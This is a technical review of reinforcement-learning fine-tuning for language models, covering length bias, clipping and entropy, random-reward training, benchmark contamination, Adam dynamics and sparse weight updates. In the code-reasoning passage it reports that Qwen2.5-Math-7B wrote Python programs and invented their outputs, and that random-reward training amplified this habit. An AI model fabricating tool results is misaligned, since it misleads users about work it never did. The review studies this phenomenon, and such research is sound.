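PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Zichen Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked do. They suspect the division came from pretraining code, where every training sequence has the same length and dividing by it is harmless. Some of these implementations are older than GRPO. So when answers grow longer during a PPO run, the length division could still be the cause.

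PPO can also affect length through the setting $\lambda$. The advantage of token $t$ is

$$
A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots
$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change in the value model's prediction after token $t$, or, at the last token, the reward minus the final prediction. If the predictions hardly change until the end, only the last $\delta$ matters. With the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, a token ten places before the end gets 60% of that final difference, and a token 100 places before it gets 0.6%. The advantages add up to about 20 times the final difference in any reasonably long answer. Dividing by length then gives an average of 0.2 times the difference for 100 tokens and 0.02 times for 1,000.

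Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO lengthens answers when the model is mostly wrong and shortens them when it is mostly right. They argue this by comparing the loss of long and short answers, which doesn't by itself show how the gradient changes length. A more direct explanation is that discounting concentrates the update on the last few dozen tokens, including the one that ends the answer. PPO therefore makes stopping at that point less likely after a wrong answer and more likely after a correct one. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the discounting, but errors in the value model can then add up over the whole answer. Fatemi and colleagues recommend against $\lambda = 1$ for long reasoning, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues got their highest rewards with it in RLHF.

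To test the prediction for wrong answers, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, so the reward did not favor any length, but the answers still grew longer. This is fairly direct evidence that PPO alone can lengthen answers. The effect depends on an inaccurate value model, because one that had learned to predict −0.5 would make the final difference zero and remove the pressure toward longer answers.

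GRPO behaved differently on the same kind of problems. All its advantages were zero, leaving only the KL penalty, and the model soon wrote fewer than 80 tokens per answer. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short answers incur a smaller penalty. But the penalty and its gradient are both zero at the starting model, so their suggestion doesn't explain why the model began to change.

### Length in DPO

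DPO scores an answer by how much its log-probability has risen relative to the reference model, summed over all its tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 100-token answer gains 1 and a 1,000-token answer gains 10. When the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, DPO can therefore lower its loss through tiny changes spread over many tokens. Those changes can also make other long answers more likely. People's preference for longer answers and the way DPO fits that preference both contribute, so we can't tell from longer answers alone how much each contributed.

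*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) compares several corrections. R-DPO has the same best policy as a reward with a fixed penalty per token, so it is equivalent to changing the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a penalty of 0.0002 per token, an extra 500 tokens multiply an answer's relative probability by $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. SimPO instead drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, so length alone no longer raises the score. But dividing by length, as GRPO also does, gives each token of a long rejected answer a weaker push than each token of a short one.

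### Telling the causes of longer answers apart

Answers can get longer because of the algorithm, because a learned reward model favors length, or because more reasoning helps the model reach correct answers. To measure the algorithm's effect, an experiment has to change the loss and keep the reward and data fixed. Fanfan Liu and colleagues did this with GSPO, which uses one probability ratio per answer and also divides by length. Their version, LUSPO, cancels the division by multiplying each answer's loss by its length.

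| Model | Length: GSPO | Length: LUSPO | Accuracy: GSPO | Accuracy: LUSPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 68.0% | 80.0% |

Removing the division by answer length made answers longer here, whereas in the Dr. GRPO experiments it kept them shorter. Fanfan Liu and colleagues attribute this to GSPO's clipping, which discards more wrong answers than correct ones. The remaining updates come mostly from correct answers, where the division favors shorter answers. The division can therefore lengthen or shorten answers, depending on whether wrong or correct answers dominate the update.

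The choice of training data can also reverse the trend. When Fanfan Liu and colleagues trained a vision-language model with GSPO on a mix of science and chart questions, its answers became much shorter. When they added harder mathematics problems, its answers became longer, which they attribute to the extra reasoning those problems need. However, harder problems also produce more wrong answers, and the length division can make wrong answers longer, so this comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

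*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) kept the algorithm fixed and varied how strongly a learned reward depended on answer length. The uncorrected score favored short answers, with a correlation of −0.43 between score and length among answers to the same problem with the same outcome. Training on this score shortened answers by 35.2%. With progressively stronger corrections for length, answer length changed by −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. A bias in the reward can therefore shift length by as much as the changes of algorithm described above. Accuracy also changed between these runs, so length alone can't explain the differences in performance.

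The benefit of longer reasoning is harder to isolate. The early growth under Dr. GRPO suggests there is one, because that run had no length division and no learned reward model. Zichen Liu and colleagues also compared answers to 500 MATH questions before and after DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Correct answers grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and wrong answers from 1,039 to 8,206. GRPO's length division favors shorter correct answers, so it can't directly explain why correct answers grew eightfold, although habits learned from long wrong answers may carry over to correct ones.

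One way to test whether long reasoning helps is to shorten a trained model's answers and check whether accuracy falls. Comparing the lengths of correct and wrong answers isn't enough, because hard problems tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes. Fatemi and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model further PPO training on only eight mathematics problems that it could sometimes solve. Average length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The rise came entirely from a multiple-choice science test, and accuracy on the three mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points. Much of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary, but probably not all of it.

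Comparing answers to the same question also removes the effect of difficulty. Zichen Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and separated those in which the model rechecked or reconsidered its work from those in which it didn't. For nearly half the questions, the answers with this self-reflection were no more accurate than the others.

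## Clipping, and what models learn from random rewards

Clipping stops a token's gradient once its probability ratio has passed a set bound, so it matters only when one batch of answers serves several updates. Which bound applies depends on the sign of the advantage:

| | Ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ | Ratio between the bounds | Ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive advantage | pushed up | pushed up | no gradient |
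| Negative advantage | no gradient | pushed down | pushed down |

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token's probability can rise or fall by a fifth of its value before the gradient stops, which leaves a rare token very little room in absolute terms. A token at 0.01 loses its gradient once it passes 0.012, but a token at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible. The upper bound therefore has no effect on tokens that start above about 0.83. Every token has a lower bound, which is 0.008 and 0.72 in these two cases.

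A token's probability can still pass these bounds, because one large update can jump past them, updates for other tokens change the same weights, and Adam's momentum can keep moving a weight after the gradient has reached zero. The bounds also move when the model writes a new batch, because all ratios return to 1. The token at 0.012 may then rise to 0.0144. Even so, a token that starts at 0.01 and stops exactly at its upper bound in ten successive batches reaches only about 0.06.

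### How clipping changes entropy

Call $-\log\pi$ the surprise of a token with probability $\pi$. Entropy, $H$, is the average surprise of the tokens that the policy writes at a given position. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each. The common token has a surprise of 0.11, each rare one has 4.6, and the entropy is 0.56. Raising the score of token $a$ slightly changes entropy at the rate

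$$
\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = \pi_a\,(-\log\pi_a - H),
$$

which is positive for tokens that are more surprising than average and negative for the others. Pushing up a rare token therefore raises entropy, and pushing up the common token lowers it.

The upper bound cancels upward updates to tokens whose probability has already risen by a fifth. The common token, at 0.9, can't rise that much, so the bound only stops rare tokens from rising further, which lowers entropy compared with the same update without clipping. The lower bound cancels downward updates to tokens whose probability has already fallen by a fifth. These are also mostly rare tokens, because the common token's score must change much more for its probability to fall from 0.9 to 0.72. Stopping rare tokens from falling further raises entropy compared with the unclipped update.

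Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy*, derive both effects for exact and natural gradient ascent. The formula is simplest when the reward is a coin flip. Positive and negative advantages then cancel on average for any token between the bounds. Above the upper bound only the negative ones still act, which gives the token a net push of $-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average advantage with negative values counted as zero. Below the lower bound the net push is $+\mu$. Multiplying each push by its effect on entropy and adding up gives, for a natural-gradient step of size $\eta$,

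$$
\Delta H \approx \eta\mu\,\big[\,p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}}-H)\;-\;p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}}-H)\,\big].
$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the total probabilities of the tokens beyond each bound, and $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are their average surprises.

Whether clipping raises or lowers entropy depends on how probability is distributed across tokens. The proofs require one token to have nearly all the probability, about 98.7% or more for small steps and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before training and at 86% of positions after 360 training steps. When Park and colleagues started from a network with freshly initialized weights, which gives all tokens similar probabilities, clipping had no clear effect on entropy.

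With both bounds at 0.2, the upper one had the stronger effect in their random-reward runs, and entropy fell. An example with two answers, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, suggests why. The gap between their scores has to change by 0.205 for the rarer answer to reach its upper bound of 0.12, but by 0.245 for it to reach its lower bound of 0.08, so random changes will cross the upper bound sooner. The average push back down from 0.12 is also about 1.4 times as strong as the push back up from 0.08. The rarer answer therefore tends to lose a little probability in each batch, and the next batch sets new bounds around the lower probability.

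The theory leaves out two features of real models, which share their weights across all tokens and usually train with AdamW. Park and colleagues tested this case by giving a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model one ordinary update with true rewards, then copying its weights and the optimizer's internal state. From that same starting point, they made the second update with neither clipping bound, only the lower, only the upper, or both. The lower bound raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper bound lowered it by about 0.0015. These changes are tiny, but they come from a single update, and the runs differed only in which bounds were applied.

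Over a whole run with true rewards, the bounds also affected how many problems the model could solve. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks and three runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with standard deviations.

| Clipping | Solved in at least one of 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both bounds at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7% | 38.0 ± 1.0% |
| No lower bound | 50.2 ± 4.7% | 35.6 ± 1.8% |
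| No upper bound | 58.5 ± 2.6% | 38.2 ± 3.1% |

Removing the upper bound let the model solve more problems when given many attempts, but did not raise its accuracy on a single attempt. In a separate search over 15 pairs of bounds, entropy was strongly correlated with the chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts but had no clear relation to average accuracy. Clipping is not the only cause of falling entropy. With true rewards, entropy fell even without an upper bound, probably because training also made wrong answers less likely.

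### DAPO, GSPO and CISPO

DAPO's "clip-higher" rule keeps the lower bound at 0.2 and raises the upper one to 0.28. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 before its gradient stops. A token at 0.9 is unaffected, because ordinary clipping already let it rise to 1. The rule therefore loosens the limit only for tokens that ordinary clipping restricts. Park and colleagues' results suggest that tightening the lower bound could have the same effect.

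A wider bound is still the same for every correct answer. In a group of eight, a correct answer's advantage is seven times as large when it is the only correct one as when seven are correct. The lone answer's ratio grows faster and reaches the bound first, as Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*. Their method, GAPO, lowers the upper bound as the number of correct answers in the group rises. With limits of 0.2 and 0.28, the bound for a group of eight is 0.28 with one correct answer, 0.246 with four and 0.2 with eight.

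Late in training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GAPO solved 10.9 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in more than 5% of attempts, compared with 6.7 to 8.6 for models trained with fixed bounds. Jia and colleagues also took a model from a fixed-bound run just as clipping became frequent and continued its training with GAPO. Over many attempts, it solved more problems than the model that kept the fixed bound, so differences from earlier in training can't explain the gap.

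GSPO clips whole answers. Its ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios,

$$
s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},
$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answer. Because averaging over many tokens keeps $s$ close to 1, the bounds are tiny, for example 0.003 below and 0.005 above in Jia and colleagues' runs. Suppose a correct answer has 1,000 tokens and one of them has doubled in probability while the rest haven't changed. GRPO ignores that token from then on, but under GSPO $s$ is only 1.0007 and the token keeps its gradient. If every token has instead become 0.6% more likely, GRPO clips nothing. GSPO drops the entire answer, which is by now about 400 times as likely as before.

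CISPO never drops a token. It multiplies the token's ordinary policy gradient by the probability ratio, but caps that multiplier and treats it as a fixed number. A token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.03 has a ratio of 3, so with a cap of 1.28 it still contributes to the update, with a multiplier of 1.28. The cap is the same for positive and negative advantages, so under a coin-flip reward the positive and negative updates cancel on average at every ratio, as long as the answer's own reward has not yet influenced the model's current weights. GSPO keeps the sign-dependent rule in the table above, so it can have the same kind of bias as GRPO.

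### Training on coin flips

A reward that ignores the answer is a good way to test an algorithm. If every answer earns 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5, so the gradient of expected reward is exactly zero. A single run can still drift, because each update depends on the random rewards in its batch, but the drift should not favor any direction. If many runs all move the same way, the cause must be the algorithm or how it acts on the starting model.

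Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this test with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that its developers had pretrained heavily on mathematics. They used 16 answers per problem, a clipping bound of 0.2 and no KL penalty. Each batch of 1,024 answers served eight updates, so clipping could take effect. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 49.4% by these amounts:

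| Which answers earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers with a final result in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards improved the model more slowly than the other rewards, but they worked at every probability tried between 0.001 and 0.7. With a probability of zero, every answer got the same reward, so the model didn't change. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved less, and only late in training.

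MATH-500 is large enough that the choice of questions can't account for a 21-point gain. But much of the gain may reflect an unusually low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score depends heavily on its prompt, and Shao and colleagues measured how far the prompt alone could raise it.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Default prompt, no training | 49.4% |
| Answer forced to begin with a plan to use Python, no training | 64.4% |
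| Meaningless placeholder text added to the prompt, no training | 68.8% |
| Default prompt, trained on random rewards | 70.8% |
| Default prompt, trained on true rewards | 78.5% |

A paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" in the prompt helped nearly as much as 300 steps of training with coin-flip rewards, although other random texts didn't always help. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise this problem for several papers on reinforcement learning. They argue that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a standard prompt with worked examples, which requires no training.

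### Habits that clipping might amplify

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so a consistent gain has to come from something the model already does. Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and then made up the output, because it couldn't run code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

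The habit also helps explain why other models didn't benefit. The Llama models that Shao and colleagues examined wrote no code before training. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but those answers were right 21% of the time, compared with 40% for its answers without code. Forcing answers to begin with Python raised the accuracy of both Qwen2.5-Math models and lowered that of the Llama and OLMo models. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the correlation alone.

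The increase in code use, from 65% to 95.6%, explains only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Rewarding answers merely for avoiding repetition also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, so training may be able to strengthen several useful habits without information about which answers are correct.

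Shao and colleagues propose that clipping explains how random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits. They derive the same net pushes as above. A token with probability 0.85 can never reach its upper bound of 1.02, so clipping can only push it up. Clipping pushes a token with probability 0.02 back down as soon as it passes 0.024. They conclude that probability concentrates on whatever the model was already likely to write. Park and colleagues derived the same effect as a loss of entropy.

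They then removed clipping in three ways: deleting it from the loss, using all 1,024 answers in a single update, and generating only 128 answers at a time. The last two leave only one update per batch, so clipping never takes effect. With clipping, accuracy and the average probability of the sampled tokens rose consistently across random seeds. Without it, accuracy did not improve on average. When they deleted clipping from the loss and kept eight updates per batch, results varied enormously, and some runs reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per batch were steadier, though those that used all 1,024 answers at once also made only an eighth as many updates, which would limit any drift.

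In June 2025, Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of their February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

### Was the benchmark in the training data?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggest that the model had memorized the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and let them continue it.

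| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: correct answer to the unfinished problem | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench: correct answer to the unfinished problem | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The LiveMathBench problems date from May 2025, after the release of both models. Qwen could hardly have completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word without having seen them.

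Results on the two AIME tests fit this explanation. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems. In Shao and colleagues' runs, training with random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 test, but the gains from uninformative rewards like these mostly disappeared on the 2025 test. Both tests are small, so these results are supporting evidence at best.

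Wu and colleagues also trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorized. The expressions had 5 or 10 steps, with 700 of each kind used for training and 300 for validation. Rewarding correct answers improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought small gains at most, which faded as the problems got longer. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

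This experiment shows that random rewards don't improve mathematical ability in general. It doesn't separate memory from habit, because a long sum may not offer the model a better style of answer to switch to. The true reward also depended on how close the answer was, so it differed from the random reward in form as well as in information. Shao and colleagues also found that the Qwen model stayed accurate on common benchmark questions when the numbers changed, which points toward habit. But the model stopped using code when a question was retold as a different story, so the habit seems tied to familiar wording.

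Memorization and clipping can both be part of the explanation, and Wu and colleagues rely on both. In their account, memorized answers consist of tokens to which the model already assigns very high probability, and clipping favors such tokens. A token with probability 0.5, which they found typical of 10-step arithmetic, has clipping bounds at 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping does not consistently push its probability up or down.

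*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorized answers inside the network and names particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. A question the model had learned to solve would also fit that definition, so the tests alone can't establish that memorization caused the gains.

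### Is clipping strong enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the idea that clipping provides a useful signal. They repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems, learning rate, group size and bound. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. From these settings they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is, on average, at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

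That comparison measures the size of the correction in one answer, so it doesn't tell us whether the correction's effect builds up over thousands of answers. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points in a different direction each time, so its sum typically grows only with the square root of the number of draws. A push one seventeenth as large, but in a constant direction, would overtake that sum after about 300 draws.

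Chen and colleagues' training runs are harder to dismiss, because accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues agree that clipping lowers entropy, which in their runs fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. But accuracy improved in some runs of each kind, so they conclude that entropy doesn't determine accuracy. Lower entropy means the model puts more of its probability on fewer answers, which helps if those answers are correct. When the same Qwen model was trained on harder problems from past AIME tests, its accuracy fluctuated without improving.

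They also explain why entropy can change without clipping, even though the expected change in every score is zero. Equal random increases and decreases in the scores don't have canceling effects on the probabilities. For a policy with two options, they calculate that average entropy falls slightly if the likelier option has a probability below 0.824 and rises if the probability is above that. A language model gives one option a very high probability for most tokens, which fits the rise they observed.

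In Chen and colleagues' experiments, random rewards also improved a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of unclipped training, before its gradients exploded around step 150. It improved with clipping too. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may have seen the benchmark, did not improve in the same way. Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination isn't the cause, but this goes too far, because they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1.

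Their own explanation is that strong models lose less advantage when random rewards replace true ones. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, true rewards give the correct answers a total advantage of $n(G-n)/G$ before division by the standard deviation. With 16 answers, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. On average, random rewards remove all of this advantage, and the amount removed varies less when most answers are correct. This can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it rises, because random rewards give the correct answers an average total advantage of exactly zero, however strong the model is.

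Park and colleagues found that random rewards with clipping lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Together with the differences in accuracy, this suggests that clipping makes many models more predictable, but that only some of them have behaviors that improve accuracy when they become more frequent.

### Algorithms that stay flat

If clipping or a similar shortcut causes accuracy to change under random rewards, algorithms without one should leave it unchanged. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO and GRPO, and with two algorithms that don't clip, RLOO and REBEL. REBEL takes pairs of answers and fits the change in their relative log-probability to the difference in their rewards, which approximates natural gradient ascent. RLOO and REBEL left accuracy roughly unchanged under random rewards and improved it under true rewards. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy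 considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

They also tested a choice between two options that are equally good on average, with no language model involved. GRPO came to favor whichever option was more likely at the start, and REINFORCE showed no such tendency. The two-answer calculation above predicts this preference for any algorithm that clips in the same way. The preference arises here without a worse option to learn from, whereas in the three-answer example exact gradient ascent favored the likelier correct answer only because there was a wrong one.

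The language-model result supports a weaker claim than the two-option result. A bias should move runs in the same direction, but GRPO's runs moved in opposite directions. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which roughly doubles its advantages here and makes each random step bigger. Some of the contrast that Oertell and colleagues found may therefore come from GRPO's noisier updates.

### Where the results still conflict

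Three groups have trained the same model on random rewards, either with and without clipping or with algorithms that don't clip, and their results conflict.

| | With clipping | Without clipping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shao and colleagues | consistent gains | no gain on average, large differences between runs |
| Chen and colleagues | accuracy can fall | accuracy often rises |
| Oertell and colleagues | up with one seed, down with another | flat (RLOO and REBEL) |

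All three are compatible with the claim that clipping lowers entropy, which a derivation and a controlled experiment both support. The dispute is over whether this improves accuracy. One possible reason for the conflict is the prompt. Chen and colleagues used their training library's default instruction to put the final answer in a box, and this model's starting accuracy can differ by almost 20 points between prompts. Another possible reason is chance, since each group made only a few runs and unclipped runs in particular varied widely.

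It is also unclear how much of the gain on MATH-500 comes from memorized problems. The partial-prompt test shows that the model had seen many of the problems, but it doesn't show that random rewards work by making the model recall them. New problems on which code reasoning helps would distinguish recall from code reasoning better than arithmetic problems do.

Clipping may also matter when rewards are partly informative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes a run with randomly corrupted rewards in which restoring the clip raised accuracy by about 6 points. The survey scores a checker by starting at one and subtracting both the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects. A coin flip scores zero, and the theory reviewed in the survey predicts that a model trained with such a checker will drift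 aimlessly instead of learning.

The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a random-reward run as a control. A single control run would not be enough, because with GRPO the same coin-flip reward can raise or lower accuracy depending on the seed.

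## Adam, momentum and the parameters that move

Clipping, length weights and group normalization all change the gradient. The weight optimizer, usually AdamW, then determines how far each weight moves. Apart from weight decay and the correction early in training, Adam's step is the learning rate $\eta$ times $m/(\sqrt{v}+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is a tiny constant and $m$ and $v$ are the running averages of the weight's gradient $g$ and of its square. Each new gradient changes the averages as follows:

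$$
m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2 .
$$

With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m$ mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and $v$ the last thousand. A weight whose gradient stays the same moves by about $\eta$ per update, however small that gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the weight moves much less, because positive and negative values cancel in $m$ but not in $v$.

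### Reward scale

Fontana and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, multiplying every reward by a constant $\phi$ leaves Adam's updates almost unchanged. The advantages and the gradient grow by the factor $\phi$, so

$$
m \to \phi m, \qquad \sqrt{v} \to \sqrt{\phi^2 v} = \phi\sqrt{v},
$$

$$
\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} \to \frac{\phi m}{\phi\sqrt{v}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.
$$

Under SGD, multiplying the rewards by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 100.

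A KL penalty in the loss breaks Adam's invariance to reward scale, because the penalty's gradient doesn't grow with the reward. Multiplying the rewards by 100 then has the same effect under Adam as dividing $\beta$ by 100. Standard GRPO avoids this because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the reward's scale before the penalty is added. The effect therefore matters mainly for algorithms without that division, such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO. Without a penalty, the invariance holds, so the constant in Dr. GRPO's length divisor has almost no effect under Adam.

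The other condition is that $\delta$ be much smaller than $\sqrt{v}$. PyTorch's default is $10^{-8}$, but Fontana and colleagues note that some reinforcement-learning code uses $10^{-5}$ and that papers often don't report the value. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most values of $\sqrt{v}$ in a GRPO run on coding problems were between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the divisor would have been nearly the same for every weight, and Adam would have behaved much like SGD with momentum.

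### The three-answer example under Adam

The same cancellation happens separately for each weight, and this can change which answers a model learns to give. In the three-answer example, the first correct answer starts six times as likely as the second and has six times the gradient, so SGD raises its score six times as fast. Under Adam, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both six times as large for the first answer, so the two scores rise by the same amount. This keeps the answers' probabilities, and therefore their gradients, at a ratio of 6 to 1, so the next update is also equal for both. When accuracy reaches 99%, the first answer is still six times as likely as the second, compared with 33 times as likely under SGD with small steps.

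In this example, the choice of weight optimizer alone changes the policy at equal reward. Sampling weakens the effect because $v$ then also includes noise, which is larger relative to the gradient for the rare answer. With one sampled answer per update and its running averages already settled, Adam initially raises the first score about 2.3 times as fast as the second. A language model has no separate weight for each answer, so the effect there could be stronger or weaker than in this example.

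### Momentum after clipping

Once clipping sets a gradient to zero, SGD no longer moves the weight. Adam does, because $m$ still contains earlier gradients. Fontana and colleagues calculate how quickly this leftover movement fades. Each further update shrinks $m$ by the factor $\beta_1$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by $\sqrt{\beta_2}$, so the step after $k$ clipped updates is

$$
\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\right)^{k}
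$$

times the last unclipped one. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the first clipped step is 92% as large and the fifth still about two-thirds as large. Together, those five steps move the weight about four times as far as the last unclipped step did. The clipped tokens can't reverse this movement until the model writes new answers.

The calculation assumes that the gradient had pointed in one direction for some time and then dropped to zero. Neither is typical of a language model. Each weight affects many tokens, and clipping usually removes the gradient of only a small share of them. In another GRPO run on coding problems, Mukherjee and colleagues compared each new gradient with the accumulated momentum. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.007, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning. Momentum can still carry updates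 past the clipping bound, but Fontana and colleagues do not report how much this happens in training.

### Which weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Training with PPO, GRPO, DPO and four other algorithms left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, including 86.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers, and training only those weights from the start produced almost the same final model.

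Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. The network usually runs on weights in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight can disappear. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with GRPO and Adam at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. About 99% of the gradients were nonzero, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one update to the next. At that learning rate, a weight of 0.01 needs around 13 full Adam steps in the same direction to move by about 0.00004, the amount needed to change its bfloat16 value. Training code normally keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small changes can add up.

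The share of weights that stay unchanged also depends on how one counts. The 2025 paper treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by 10% and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that accounts for each weight's size. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared.

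Learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two kinds of training. Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO variant made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged, against 69.8% with it). Based on the momentum measurements, the difference may also depend on whether successive gradients agree. When they do, as in supervised fine-tuning, small steps add up until they cross the rounding threshold, but many of the steps cancel if the gradients point in unrelated directions.

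The starting model influences which weights change visibly. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. They examined one layer and found that, of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs, about 58% changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. They attribute this overlap to the structure that pretraining gives the weights, and report that it disappeared when they rotated weight matrices without changing what the model computes. But rotation also changes which weights are small, and small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of pretrained structure from the effect of rounding.

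Two runs that change the same weights don't necessarily learn the same thing. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the directions of whole updates and found that different reinforcement-learning runs, unlike supervised ones, did not converge on shared main directions. Sparsity probably doesn't explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, either. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small-network experiments, KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than weight changes did.

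### Plain SGD instead of Adam

SGD normally trains large language models poorly. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it in reinforcement learning by removing Adam's two parts separately and together. RMSProp keeps the division by $\sqrt{v}$ but drops momentum, SGD with momentum drops only the division, and plain SGD drops both. They trained three models on mathematics with GRPO and a KL penalty of 0.001. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics and science benchmarks, first with answers limited to about 3,000 tokens, as in training, and then to about 8,000.

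| Model | AdamW | RMSProp | SGD with momentum | SGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6%, 69.5% | 57.5%, 71.1% | 47.1%, 67.3% | 55.8%, 70.0% |
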